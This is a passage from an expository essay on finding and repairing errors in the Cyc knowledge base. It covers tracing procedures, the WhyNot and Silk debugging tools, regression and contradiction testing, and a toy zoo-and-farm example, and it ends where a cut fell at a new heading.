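*Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that TEIRESIAS largely left the expert to decide which rule was at fault. The program found the relevant rules and put them in a useful order, and the expert judged whether each one was right. The team's attempts to rely less on knowledge engineers were "largely unsuccessful".

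*Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes an attempt to have the program do more of this work. The program's designers recorded the beliefs that supported each rule, so that after a failure the program could look for any that might be false. They had built only a simple version to show the idea was feasible. Such a program would have little to check where Cyc records only the author and date of a commonsense rule.

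### A procedure for wrong answers

*Knowledge-Level Debugging*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a general version of this search:

1. Take the false conclusion and find the rule that produced it.
2. Ask someone who knows the subject whether each condition of that rule is true.
3. If every condition is true, the rule is at fault.
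4. If a condition is false, go back to step 1 and treat that condition as the false conclusion.

If the search reaches a false statement that somebody entered directly as a fact, that fact is the mistake.

The textbook's example is a knowledge base about the wiring of a house. The system concludes that a lamp is lit when it is actually off. The rule behind this conclusion requires that the lamp work and have power, and the user knows it has no power. She asks how the system concluded that it does, and traces the error back from wire to wire until she reaches a rule stating that wire 1 is live if wire 3 is live and switch 3 is up. Wire 3 is live and switch 3 is up, but wire 1 is dead, so this rule must be wrong. It should name switch 1 instead of switch 3. Finding the faulty rule takes six yes-or-no answers.

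The procedure needs a person because the system cannot check its conclusion against the house. The conclusion that the lamp is lit follows from the system's assertions, so finding the error requires outside information, such as whether a wire is live. An electrician can do this without any training in AI, because the engine has already found a derivation and she only has to judge the statements in it. She doesn't need to know how the engine chose among its rules or how long it searched.

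The number of questions depends on the length of the derivation, not on how many other assertions are in the knowledge base, which is a big advantage over prediction. If a chain has twenty rules with three conditions each, the procedure takes at most sixty questions, whether the knowledge base contains a thousand assertions or 30 million.

However, the person must be able to answer the questions. For instance, checking the vitamin D step in Lenat's Cleveland Clinic example requires laboratory data. Poole and Mackworth also assume that she knows what each symbol means. If a misleading name causes her to call a false condition true, the procedure will identify the wrong rule.

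### Applying the procedure to Pat

Suppose a zookeeper asks about Pat, a platypus, and the system answers that Pat has feathers. The answer is false, and the rule behind it is assertion 5, "Animals that lay eggs have feathers." The rule's only condition, that Pat lays eggs, is true, so the procedure identifies assertion 5 as the mistake.

But assertion 5 is true on the poultry farm, where it belongs. The context link, assertion 9, causes the error, and the procedure never checks it because it isn't one of the conditions of assertion 5.

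An engineer could fix this by treating the context link as a premise. The procedure would then start a step further back, with the claim that assertion 5 holds in the zoo. This claim depends on assertion 5 holding on the farm and on the zoo context having access to everything in the farm context. The first condition is true, so the inspector has to consider the second.

Assertion 9 records a decision about how to organise the knowledge base. To judge whether that decision was a good one, she needs some understanding of the system as well as knowledge of platypuses, and the same is true for similar errors. If the justification lists assertions 7, 3 and 5 but leaves out the context link, even a careful reader may confidently identify the wrong assertion.

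Defaults cause a similar problem. If someone deletes assertion 3, "Platypuses lay eggs", the system will conclude that Pat does not lay eggs, because Pat is a mammal and mammals by default do not. The only condition, that Pat is a mammal, is true, so the procedure wrongly identifies the rule about mammals as the mistake. The rule is a good default, but the knowledge base is missing an exception to it, and the justification cannot list the missing assertion.

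Poole and Mackworth wrote their procedure for rules that hold without exception, and it works for such rules. The TEIRESIAS session is closer to Cyc. MYCIN's wrong answer depended on *not* knowing the organism's family, and the expert could say that Rule 184 was correct in general but should not have applied here. Since most of Cyc's assertions are defaults, a tracing tool for Cyc would need to ask separately whether a rule is correct in general and whether it should have applied in the case at hand.

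### When there is no justification to read

A missing answer is harder to trace than a wrong one because the engine has no successful derivation to show. It may have tried thousands of paths that all failed, most of them probably unrelated to the answer the user expected.

*WhyNot* (Chalupsky and Russ, 2002) lists the common causes of a wrong or missing answer. The knowledge base may lack a fact or a rule. The inference engine may run out of time, reach its limit on search length, or lack a method for finding certain answers. The user may ask about something outside the system's vocabulary, or ask a question that doesn't express what she meant. An assertion may be wrong, or the software may have a bug. The system can report some of these causes, such as an unknown term or an expired time limit, but others produce no message.

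MYCIN's developers had already run into this difficulty. MYCIN kept a record of the rules it used, so it could easily explain how it had reached a conclusion. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, explaining why it had *not* reached one required additional machinery to find rules that might have been relevant and determine why MYCIN hadn't applied them.

Poole and Mackworth give a procedure for missing answers too. The user starts with a true statement that the system can't derive, and looks for a rule that concludes it and whose conditions are all true. If she finds one, the system must also be unable to derive at least one of those conditions, so she repeats the search with that condition. If she finds none, the knowledge base is missing a fact or rule that would establish the statement she is checking.

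In the second wiring example, the lamp is lit but the system can't conclude this. The user traces the problem to a wire that can get its power in two ways, depending on whether switch 2 is up or down. She knows the switch is down, so she follows the rule for that case. The system can show that the wire on the other side of the switch is live, but it doesn't contain the fact that switch 2 is down. Once she adds that fact, the system can conclude that the lamp is lit.

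The procedure assumes that an answer is missing only because an assertion is missing. This is often untrue in Cyc, since Sharma and colleagues got many more answers just by changing the order of the search. A user who followed the procedure on one of those questions could reach a rule whose conditions are all true, and find that the engine can derive each condition separately. This is a good clue that the engine ran out of time, but the procedure has no next step for it.

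The procedure can also mislead someone when the knowledge is in another context. Suppose a user asks in the zoo context, which has no access to the farm context's rules, whether the keepers feed Henny grain. No feeding rule is visible there, so following the procedure, she would add one. She might duplicate a rule that already exists in the farm context, because the procedure has no step for checking there.

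In the wiring example, the user chooses between at most two rules at each step, but a large knowledge base can have many more to choose from. Chalupsky and Russ found that the Cyc relation for where an object is located had hundreds of rules associated with it. A person can't reasonably examine that many at every step, so a useful tool has to select which ones to show.

### Ranking the answers that almost worked

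WhyNot makes this selection by building partial proofs, which are derivations that would be complete if certain unknown facts were true. It ranks these proofs and shows the user the best ones. WhyNot resembles the tool that Lenat described to Fridman for suggesting what Cyc was missing.

Chalupsky and Russ illustrate it with a small knowledge base about Fred and his parent Phil. Its rules state that citizens of a country speak its national language, that people born in a country have its language as their native language, and that children speak their parents' native language. When a user asks whether Fred speaks German, the system answers "unknown", since it has no information about where Fred or Phil comes from. WhyNot then finds these possible explanations:

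| What would have to be true | Missing facts | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phil was born in Germany | 1 | 0.708 |
| Fred is a German citizen | 1 | 0.556 |
| Susi is Fred's parent and was born in Germany | 2 | 0.208 |

By default the program hides explanations that score below 0.3, so the user would see only the first two. It also rejects a proof in which Fred is his own parent, because the knowledge base rules that out.

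To calculate a score, WhyNot gives each condition 1 if it is known to be true, −1 if it is known to be false, and 0 if it is unknown. It then takes a weighted average of the conditions in a rule:

score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the score of one condition and *wᵢ* is its weight. If any condition is definitely false, the combination gets −1. The program also lowers the score somewhat each time it applies a rule, and by more in longer chains because these are more likely to be wrong.

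The explanation about Fred's citizenship requires that he is a person, that he is a citizen of Germany, and that Germany's national language is German. Two of these three conditions are known, so an ordinary average would be 0.67. The program gives 0.556 because it puts less weight on routine conditions such as "Fred is a person" and then applies the reduction for using a rule. The explanation about Phil also lacks only one fact, but scores higher because more of the facts it needs are already known.

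A high score therefore means that Phil being born in Germany would fit neatly with what the system already contains, not that it is probably true. Fred may have learned German at school, in which case both displayed explanations could be wrong. As in the procedure for wrong answers, a person has to check the facts.

### Trying WhyNot on Cyc

Chalupsky and Russ connected WhyNot to a version of Cyc with more than a million facts and 35,000 rules. Their work was part of a DARPA-funded project to let specialists, such as microbiologists, build knowledge bases with little help from knowledge engineers.

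In one reported query, Cyc found no answer when asked whether anthrax can lethally infect animals, although it contained the fact that anthrax can infect mammals. It also had a rule that if an organism can infect one kind of host, it can infect any narrower kind, so an organism that can infect mammals can infect sheep. WhyNot found a partial proof that lacked only the statement that animals are a kind of mammal.

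That statement is false. The question was too general, because it asked about animals when the relevant knowledge was about mammals, and nothing was missing from the knowledge base. Most people would still answer yes, since in ordinary English an organism that infects mammals infects animals. WhyNot usefully located the relevant part of Cyc, but a user who took its suggestion literally would have added a serious error to the classification. The developers had not found a reliable way for the program to recognise such cases.

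Searching for partial proofs also takes more computation than searching for complete ones. An ordinary search can abandon a rule as soon as one condition fails, but WhyNot has to continue because the failed condition may be the missing fact. In early trials on Cyc, the program ran out of time before it had tried all the relevant rules. Its developers then had it divide the remaining time equally among the rules for each question. With their three-minute limit, if a question had 300 relevant rules, each would initially get 0.6 seconds.

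The anthrax explanation took about 30 seconds the first time, including loading knowledge from Cyc, and later requests took less than 5 seconds. This is acceptable for a user who would otherwise spend much longer searching by hand. But the project's evaluation was not yet complete, so Chalupsky and Russ give no figures for how often WhyNot found the real cause. WhyNot was also designed mainly for missing facts and had no specific support for finding missing rules or false assertions.

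### Defeated arguments and unfinished searches

Sometimes the engine finds an argument for the expected answer but rejects it in favour of a stronger one. *Advanced Knowledge Base Debugging for Rulelog* (Andersen, Benyo and colleagues, 2013) describes tools that show the user when this happens. Rulelog is a logical language with defaults, exceptions and priorities. Its developers implemented it most fully in a system called Silk and partly in Cyc.

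In one example, a knowledge base contains the rule that eukaryotic cells have nuclei and a higher-priority rule that red blood cells, a subclass of eukaryotic cells, do not. A user who expected a particular red blood cell to have a nucleus can open a display that lists the arguments on both sides, marks the defeated one, and shows the priority that decided between them. She can then dispute the facts, either of the rules, or the priority. For a knowledge base made up mostly of defaults, this is much more informative than a list of the assertions behind the winning argument.

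Other Silk tools help when the engine takes too long or never stops. One lists which smaller queries the engine ran most often and which produced the most answers. Another records the order of events, so a user can reconstruct how the search developed. Recording everything usually slows the system by no more than 70 to 80 percent. The developers analysed records with hundreds of millions of entries, too many to read individually, so the tools group similar queries together.

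A tool called Terminyzer looks for sequences of questions and rules that keep repeating. Suppose an engineer writes "every person has a mother, who is also a person". The engine could apply the rule to Fred, then to his mother, then to her mother, and so on without end. The rule sounds reasonable, so someone reading it may not notice the problem. Terminyzer can identify the rules involved, and in some cases it suggests postponing a question until the engine has more information.

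Silk's users can also limit the search, for example by capping how deeply such descriptions may be nested. The system marks answers beyond the limit as "undefined", which helps users tell a question the engine has not settled from one it has answered with no.

These tools require more knowledge of the system than the textbook procedure does. Andersen and colleagues advise users to check first whether a question took unexpectedly long. If it didn't, users examine the arguments and look for wrong or missing assertions, which mostly requires knowing the subject. If it did, they examine the search records, which requires understanding how the engine works.

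The developers report using the tools effectively on knowledge bases with up to tens of thousands of rules, and on reasoning translated from Cycorp's inference engine. They do not report a user study, and they acknowledge that helping subject experts without training in logic "requires considerable further research". TEIRESIAS was meant for the same kind of expert more than thirty years earlier.

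### Language models as assistants

Language models could make these tools easier to use by explaining a derivation in ordinary English or suggesting which assertion is wrong. *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) gives a reason to be careful, although in its experiments a logical reasoner corrects a language model, not the reverse. The questions concern knowledge written in OWL 2 DL, a standard logical language for describing classes and their relations. The language models were too cautious about giving negative answers, even when the assertions implied them.

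Asking the model to try again made up for most of this weakness, and giving it a brief message with the reasoner's verdict made up for nearly all of it. A more detailed hint that was logically correct but didn't suit the kind of question worked less well than just asking again. So a language model that receives a correct justification from Cyc may still misjudge it because of its wording. The experiment does not test whether a model can find or repair a faulty assertion.

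More modestly, a language model could answer the yes-or-no questions in Poole and Mackworth's procedure. Most are ordinary questions about the world, such as whether platypuses lay eggs, and the model would not have to understand the engine. But it would have to be very accurate. If a derivation requires twelve answers and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it has about a 54 percent chance of getting all twelve right. A human expert with the same error rate would do no better, but she might stop to reconsider a surprising result.

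Accurate information about the world also wouldn't lead the model to assertion 9. To find it, the model would need the information that the rule about feathers came from the poultry farm, and would have to trace why the zoo was using that rule.

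## Finding errors that no question has yet exposed

A zookeeper who gets the answer that Pat has feathers can trace the error from that answer. Until somebody asks about Pat, the error is still there, but nobody has a reason to look for it. Reading all of Cyc and checking how its assertions combine would take far too long, so finding such errors requires a narrower search.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, presumes in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) that nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true, because people wrote them by hand. Even so, if 99.9 percent of 30 million assertions were true, 30,000 would be false. Davis suspects that people may also have used symbols inconsistently, so that one assertion is true under one interpretation of a symbol and another under a slightly different one. He thinks only a very careful analysis would reveal this. Missing knowledge is even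 harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of common-sense knowledge.

### Reading the concepts that others depend on

An inspector who can read only a small part of the knowledge base should probably start with its most general concepts, because a mistake there can affect every concept below them. The philosopher Jack Copeland did this in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997). He worked from accounts of Cyc that Lenat and Guha published in 1990, which define a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold is the set of all gold nuggets, rings, necklaces and teeth.

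One of his seven objections concerns a gold nugget that contains some quartz:

1. If the nugget counts as an instance of gold, it also counts as an instance of quartz.
2. The nugget therefore belongs to both sets, so the two substances overlap, although gold and quartz are quite distinct.
3. Suppose that every instance of gold happened to contain quartz, and every instance of quartz contained gold. The two sets would have the same members.
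4. Sets with the same members are identical, so gold and quartz would be the same substance.

Copeland argues that "instance of gold" has no definite meaning until the definition settles cases such as a nugget in which a thin layer of quartz divides the gold into two regions. Lenat and Guha could reply that only the pure gold inside the nugget is an instance of gold, but someone would still have to decide whether the two regions are one instance or two.

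His discussion of cause and effect is more useful for debugging. In his example, an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes, aims at Freda's head and pulls the trigger. The system contains two defaults: a loaded gun stays loaded until someone fires it, and a living thing stays alive. Either the gun stayed loaded and Freda is dead, or she is still alive and the gun somehow became unloaded. One default fails in each case, so the defaults alone don't settle what happened.

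Guha's solution was to have Cyc prefer the story with fewer changes that no causal assertion could explain. Cyc has an assertion that shooting a person with a loaded gun causes death, which would explain Freda's death. If nothing in the knowledge base explains how a gun becomes unloaded, Cyc correctly concludes that she died. Copeland pointed out that this works only until an engineer adds another true assertion, that removing the bullets causes a gun to be unloaded. Both changes then have a possible cause, and Cyc can no longer choose between the stories.

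A stored question about Freda would keep passing until somebody entered that ordinary fact about bullets. Copeland could find the fault while the answer was still right because he was reading about the method that produced it.

He predicted that mistakes in Cyc's basic concepts would matter little while the knowledge base was small but would disrupt it as it grew. He reported no wrong answers from Cyc, so his paper is good evidence that the published design had faults, but not that those faults did much damage.

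Readers also tend to find the mistakes they are trained to look for. In his argument, Copeland gives gold a melting point of 653°C, a density of 8.3 and an atomic weight of 179. The correct figures are about 1,064°C, 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre and 197. His logic doesn't depend on these numbers, but a philosopher checking Cyc's treatment of sets could easily have missed the same errors in the knowledge base.

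### Rerunning stored questions

Cycorp's staff can also ask the engine questions whose answers they already know. Jarrold (2003), in *Using an Ontology to Evaluate a Large Rule Based Ontology*, describes a testing system he built at the company between about 1997 and 2001. By March 2001 it was rerunning about 200 regression tests every night. It started a fresh copy of Cyc, replayed several thousand recent edits by the knowledge engineers, and then asked the questions, which took most of the night. In the last months of these runs, it found at least one new problem a day on average.

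When a test failed, another program could find the edit responsible by replaying the previous day's edits and rerunning the test at points along the way. If each run halved the number of edits that could be responsible, the program could find one edit among 4,000 in about twelve runs.

By definition, Cyc has already passed a regression test at least once. These tests are good at catching an edit that breaks a working answer, but they can't reveal an answer that has always been wrong. To find those errors, Jarrold's system included challenge tests, which Cyc might not yet be able to pass.

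In 2004 Cycorp had 2,606 stored tests, ran them weekly and was adding dozens more each week. Besides the question and the expected answer, each test recorded who was responsible for it and any related reports in Bugzilla, a program for tracking software defects. Siegel and colleagues had connected the two so that Cyc could update the bug reports itself, and they describe four of the possible cases:

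| Test result | Existing bug report | What Cyc does |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | None | Opens a report containing the results and links it to the test |
| Fails | Marked as fixed | Reopens the report and adds the new results |
| Passes | Marked as fixed but not verified | Marks it as verified |
| Passes | Marked as fixed and verified | Nothing |

This record-keeping is useful because staff find out within about a week if a repair has stopped working. But "verified" means only that one stored question now gets its expected answer.

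By a rough estimate, such tests can cover only a small part of the knowledge base. If each test used 20 assertions and no two tests shared any, the 2,606 tests would use 52,120 assertions, or 2.6 percent of the nearly 2 million in Cyc at the time. The real share was probably lower, since many tests must have relied on the same basic assertions. Using every assertion once would take about 100,000 tests. At fifty new tests a week, writing the rest would take another 37 years, even if Cyc stopped growing.

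Coverage of combinations is far lower. Twenty assertions form 190 pairs, so all the tests together would cover about half a million of the 2 trillion pairs in the knowledge base, or one in four million. Most of those 2 trillion pairs, though, consist of assertions unrelated to each other.

Using an assertion in a test does not show that it is correct. The false assertion "Animals that lay eggs have feathers" passes every test about hens. Staff typically wrote tests for particular projects, so they probably gave less attention to subjects that no current project needed.

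The calculation understates one strength of these tests, because a test can also detect harmful additions well outside the 20 assertions it normally uses. The test fails if someone adds an assertion anywhere in Cyc that defeats the argument behind the expected answer or slows the search too much.

### Searching for contradictions

Someone has to know the right answer to write a stored test, but not to search for contradictions. If assertions that are supposed to hold without exception contradict each other, at least one must be false.

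The simplest checks test whether the vocabulary is consistent. Cyc contains a rule that brothers are siblings, so anything that can be a brother must also be allowed as a sibling. Jarrold's integrity tests checked for pairs of relations that violated such requirements. They also rechecked old assertions, because although Cyc rejects badly formed sentences on entry, a sentence that was acceptable years ago may violate a restriction that has since been tightened.

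A theorem prover can search more deeply. Instead of asking it a question, an inspector gives it a group of assertions and has it try to derive both a statement and its opposite. Suppose someone adds a tenth line to the base context of the zoo example:

10\. No mammal has feathers.

The prover can then derive a contradiction in the zoo context:

- Pat is a platypus (7) and platypuses are mammals (1), so Pat has no feathers (10).
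- Pat is a platypus (7) and platypuses lay eggs (3), so Pat has feathers (5).

The inspector has to consider the five assertions in the derivation and the link between the contexts. This is the tracing problem discussed above, but she reaches it before anyone has asked about Pat.

Without line 10, the prover would find no contradiction in Pat having feathers. The original nine lines are consistent once the exception for platypuses is taken into account, because they could all be true in a world where platypuses had feathers and ate grain. A contradiction search can catch a mistake only if someone has also entered something that conflicts with it, so the search works best in subjects where engineers have written many statements about what cannot be true.

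Defaults make the search much harder. If the prover treats "mammals do not lay eggs" as holding without exception, it will report a conflict with "platypuses lay eggs", although both lines are fine. Most of Cyc's assertions are defaults, so a search that ignored exceptions would probably produce mostly false alarms. Engineers could instead search for conflicting defaults that the engine has no basis for ranking. If line 10 were a default, it would conflict with the rule about egg-laying animals, and neither rule is more specific than the other. A list of such ties would show engineers which conflicts they still had to resolve.

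Microtheories also complicate the search, because their designers allowed different contexts to disagree. The prover has to examine each context separately, together with everything it inherits. In the poultry-farm context, it would find no contradiction even with line 10. The lines available there imply that no platypuses exist. This is false, but it contradicts nothing in that context because Pat appears only in the zoo context. An inspector would therefore have to repeat the search in each of Cyc's 10,000 or so named contexts, and in any new combination of them that an application used.

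Cycorp's theorem prover kept running out of time even on ordinary queries, so checking an entire context for contradictions at once is unlikely to work. A more practical method would be to start with one symbol, such as the one for feathers, and collect the assertions that use it, then those that share a symbol with them. The prover would check only this small group, so it would miss any contradiction that depended on an assertion outside it.

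A search that finds no contradiction is fairly weak evidence that the knowledge base is consistent. In standard first-order logic, a prover with unlimited time will find any contradiction that exists, but no method can confirm in every case that there isn't one.

Cyc can also encounter contradictions while answering questions. In the 1990 design, according to Copeland, it first tried to reject one of the premises, using engineers' notes on matters such as which premises were least likely to turn out false. If that failed, it compared the two arguments by criteria that Copeland considered weak. Cyc may then still be able to answer the question, but staff need a record of the conflict to correct its cause.

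### Letting the engine draw conclusions nobody asked for

Jarrold also tried a method he called rumination, in which the engine works on very open questions and people review its conclusions. One question was, in effect, whether anyone feels any emotion, to any degree, about any event or object. Cyc returned hundreds of answers. Most were right, and some were surprisingly good. For example, it concluded that Abraham Lincoln felt fear when he was assassinated.

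Cyc also concluded that Hillary Clinton felt no dislike at all towards Bill Clinton. This was around the end of his presidency, after the scandal over his affair with Monica Lewinsky. The justification had four parts:

- Spouses love each other.
- Love and dislike are contrary emotions.
- If a person feels one emotion towards someone, she feels no contrary emotion towards them.
- Bill Clinton is Hillary Clinton's spouse.

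Each part looks roughly correct, so a reader checking them one at a time would probably approve them all. Jarrold suggested that engineers could either distinguish a momentary feeling of love from a lasting attachment, or add an exception for infidelity and then record the affair in the knowledge base.

In 2000 he ran a larger trial. Cyc spent eight and a half hours on open questions about 634 arbitrarily chosen relations and produced 6,229 conclusions. One was that Vienna is wet, because the Danube is a liquid that touches Vienna and a rule stated that any object touched by a liquid is wet. Staff rewrote the rule to say that the object is at least partly wet. Copeland's nugget raises a similar difficulty, since it is only partly gold, but here the engine produced a definite false conclusion that an engineer could fix.

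Jarrold informally estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 conclusions were bad, or about 6 to 600 in this trial. That estimate is very imprecise, but it is compatible with Ernest Davis's view that almost all the assertions are true. For example, if four independent premises each hold in 99 percent of the cases they cover, all four hold together in about 96 percent, so about one conclusion in 25 would lack support.

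Rumination would probably expose the error about Pat. Someone would have to ask what has feathers in the zoo context, and the engine would return Pat along with Henny. The reviewer would not need to suspect the poultry-farm rules or even have read them.

The main drawback is the time reviewers need. At six seconds per conclusion, the speed at which Cycorp's volunteers later judged simple suggestions, reviewers would need more than ten hours to read all 6,229. Jarrold hoped that software could filter out the banal ones. A language model might now do much of this filtering, though staff would have to check a sample of what it discarded.

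Rumination does little to reveal gaps, because a list of conclusions doesn't directly show what is missing from it. It also misses false conclusions that the engine would have reached with more time.

### Vaughan Pratt's visit

Gaps are easier to find for someone who doesn't know what the staff have entered. In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project with a long list of questions. Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a message to an email list, summarises what Pratt reported:

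| What Cyc contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

According to Finney, Cyc had no assertion that food and drink are normally separate categories, so it couldn't rule out that any particular food was a drink. If someone had mistakenly entered "bread is a drink", a search for contradictions would have missed the error. Cyc could later reject the claim that Witbrock was lawn furniture because it contained a similar general assertion about separate categories.

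Pratt never got to ask most of his questions. *CYC: Building HAL*, a student essay by Stoffer (2000), quotes a few. One says that Tom is 3 inches taller than Dick, who is 2 inches taller than Harry, and asks how much taller Tom is than Harry. Pratt also planned to ask whether Tom could be taller than himself, or shorter than Dick. According to Finney, the session made it obvious that the prepared questions were far beyond what anyone could expect of Cyc. That judgement was made during a short visit, so it is weaker evidence than recorded wrong answers would have been.

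According to Stoffer, Pratt ended his report by saying he had set his expectations too high. He was blunter in Stanford Magazine, saying that Cyc's reasoning ability and knowledge had not lived up to their billing.

Cyc's defenders could point to a different result, from a Pentagon comparison in July 1998 described in a newspaper article that Finney discusses. Cyc and about a dozen other systems each received 300 pages of data, followed by complicated strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored better than all the others put together. Another member of the email list took this as strong evidence that Cyc was well ahead of its competitors, and suggested that Pratt create his own measures if he wanted more objective ones.

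Finney thought the two results were compatible, which seems right. The Pentagon's teams first entered the knowledge they would need, so the comparison tested how well Cyc combined facts it had been given. Pratt asked about things he assumed were already in Cyc. Only Pratt's approach can expose gaps in Cyc's general common sense.

His findings are now very old. *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) puts Cyc at about 400,000 significant assertions around that time, a small fraction of its later size. Cyc may well now contain all the facts in the table's right-hand column, but outsiders lack a more recent test of the same kind. Finney knew of no outside analyst whom the project had invited since Pratt. Stephen Reed, who had worked at Cycorp for seven years, wrote in a 2008 email quoted by Richfield that he knew of no critiques of Cyc from the previous few years.

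### What outsiders can still examine

Outsiders could once query OpenCyc without asking Cycorp. Its last version, released in June 2012, had 239,000 concepts and just over 2 million facts, mostly classifications. OpenCyc never included most of Cyc's rules, and Cycorp withdrew it in 2017. Anyone who kept a copy can still look for mistakes in the classifications, but cannot tell whether Cycorp has since corrected them.

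A less direct source is CycIC, a set of questions that Cyc generated for testing other AI systems. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, studied the patterns behind the questions, mainly to learn about Cyc. One pattern, about whether an object would be damaged when it hit concrete, accounted for 247 questions. Davis concluded that Cyc had a huge taxonomy and "a random collection of inference techniques". Since somebody chose which patterns to use, the data set may represent the rest of Cyc poorly.

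In his 2016 paper, Ernest Davis proposed an external evaluation of Cyc. Four or five experts would each spend several months on it over a couple of years, with help from someone at Cycorp. They would study one or a few subjects closely and report what they found, including gaps, without giving a score. They would also pose collections of commonsense problems and, for each failure, determine whether the knowledge was missing or the engine had failed to use it. Davis also wanted Cycorp to suggest suitable subjects, because outsiders had no clear idea what Cyc was supposed to be able to do.

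### Estimating how many errors remain

The simplest way to estimate how many errors an incomplete search has missed is to check a random sample. If reviewers examined 3,000 randomly chosen assertions and found none that were false, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 assertions in the whole knowledge base were false. At three minutes each, this would take 150 hours. The estimate would cover only assertions that are false on their own and that the reviewers could recognise as false.

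To find errors that arise from combinations, they could sample conclusions, as Jarrold did, but record a judgment on each one instead of forming a general impression. A sample of 6,229 conclusions is large enough to give a much more precise estimate than his, at least for the kinds of questions that produced them.

Two teams can also estimate how many errors remain by searching the same part of the knowledge base separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it also found about 30 percent of all the errors, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain.

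This calculation assumes that a team is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other team found it. In practice, both teams would tend to find the obvious errors and miss the difficult ones, which makes the estimate too low. Two teams who read the zoo example line by line might both miss assertion 9. The estimate would be more reliable if the teams worked differently, with one reading assertions and the other reviewing the engine's conclusions.

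## Whether a correction stays where it is made

An engineer who has found the sentence behind a bad answer can delete it quickly, but other answers may depend on it. In the zoo example, the system wrongly concludes that the keepers feed grain to Pat the platypus, because assertion 9 lets the zoo use a poultry farm's rules. The engineer wants to remove this conclusion without losing a correct one that relies on the same rules, that the keepers feed grain to Henny the hen.

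### Withdrawing an assertion

Cyc stores many of the conclusions it has derived, so deleting an assertion could leave conclusions behind that no longer have any basis. Truth maintenance is the bookkeeping that prevents this. When the engine stores a conclusion, it also records which assertions and earlier conclusions it used. For the zoo context, the records might look like this:

| Conclusion | Depends on |
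|---|---|
| Pat lays eggs | 3 and 7 |
| Pat has feathers | "Pat lays eggs", 5 and 9 |
| The keepers feed Pat grain | "Pat has feathers", 6 and 9 |
| Henny lays eggs | 4 and 8 |
| Henny has feathers | "Henny lays eggs", 5 and 9 |
| The keepers feed Henny grain | "Henny has feathers", 6 and 9 |

Suppose the engineer deletes assertion 5, "Animals that lay eggs have feathers."

1. The program looks up the conclusions that used assertion 5 and finds the two about feathers.
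2. It checks whether either has another derivation. Neither does, so it removes both.
3. It does the same for the conclusions that depended on those two, and removes both conclusions about grain.
4. The conclusions about eggs never used assertion 5, so they stay.

If a keeper has looked at Henny and entered "Henny has feathers" in the zoo context, that statement no longer depends on assertion 5, so the program keeps it, along with the conclusion about her grain. It still removes the conclusions about Pat's feathers and grain.

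The program has to check that every chain of support leads back to assertions that somebody entered, because two conclusions can support each other in a circle. Suppose the farm context also contained the rule "Animals with feathers lay eggs." The engine could then conclude that Henny lays eggs because she has feathers, and that she has feathers because she lays eggs. If someone deleted "Hens lay eggs", each conclusion would still have a derivation, but only from the other one, so a program that just counted derivations would keep both.

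With defaults, deleting an assertion can add conclusions as well as remove them. If someone deleted assertion 3, the exception for platypuses, the system would conclude that Pat does not lay eggs. That conclusion depends partly on there being no exception, so the system has to recheck it whenever someone adds or removes one.

Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe a practical use of this bookkeeping. Their system, PROSE, worked out which parts made up a complete order for AT&T's telephone equipment. A user could withdraw one choice partway through without losing the rest of her work. Repairing a knowledge base is harder, because a deleted rule can affect everyone who uses the system, while her choice affected only her own order.

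Truth maintenance removes the conclusion about Henny's grain as readily as the one about Pat's, because it tracks what supports each conclusion and not whether the conclusion is true. But before deleting anything, an engineer can use it to list the stored conclusions she would lose, which someone editing a network's weights cannot do. The list omits answers that the engine computes only on request and does not store.

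### Four repairs for Pat

All four obvious repairs stop the system from concluding that Pat gets grain. They differ in what happens to Henny and in which errors they leave.

| Repair | Does Henny still get grain? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 9, the link to the farm | No | The zoo has no feeding rules |
| Delete 5, the rule about feathers | No | The farm loses the rule too |
| Limit 5 to birds | Only after someone adds that hens are birds | A penguin would get grain |
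| Add an exception for platypuses | Yes | A crocodile would get feathers and grain |

Removing assertion 9 stops the zoo from using any of the farm's assertions. Answers about the farm don't change, but the engineer now has to write feeding rules for the zoo's hens. If she copies the farm's rules, somebody will have to remember to update both sets.

Deleting assertion 5 is worse because it also harms the farm's system, where the rule gave correct answers. That system can no longer derive that hens have feathers, so the rule about feeding grain to feathered animals no longer applies to them.

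If the engineer limits assertion 5 to birds, it becomes "Birds that lay eggs have feathers", which is true on the farm and in the zoo. But Henny loses her grain, because none of the nine assertions states that hens are birds, an obvious fact that nobody had needed to enter before. Once the engineer adds it, Henny gets grain and Pat does not.

But suppose the zoo later acquires a penguin, and someone correctly enters that penguins are birds and lay eggs. The system correctly concludes that the penguin has feathers, but it also concludes that the keepers feed it grain, when penguins eat fish. The repair corrected the rule about feathers but left assertion 6 unchanged, and that assertion also holds only on a poultry farm.

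The exception "Platypuses do not have feathers" overrides assertion 5 because it is more specific. It takes one line and doesn't affect Henny, so an engineer with a deadline would probably choose it. But the general error remains, so if the zoo acquires a crocodile and someone enters that crocodiles lay eggs, the system will conclude that the crocodile has feathers and eats grain.

A regression test about Henny's grain would fail if an engineer removed assertion 9, deleted assertion 5, or limited 5 to birds without adding that hens are birds. But tests about grain would not catch a bad fifth repair, deleting the true assertion "Platypuses lay eggs". Pat would no longer get feathers or grain and Henny would keep hers, so both tests would pass, although the system would now conclude that platypuses do not lay eggs.

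### What the authors meant

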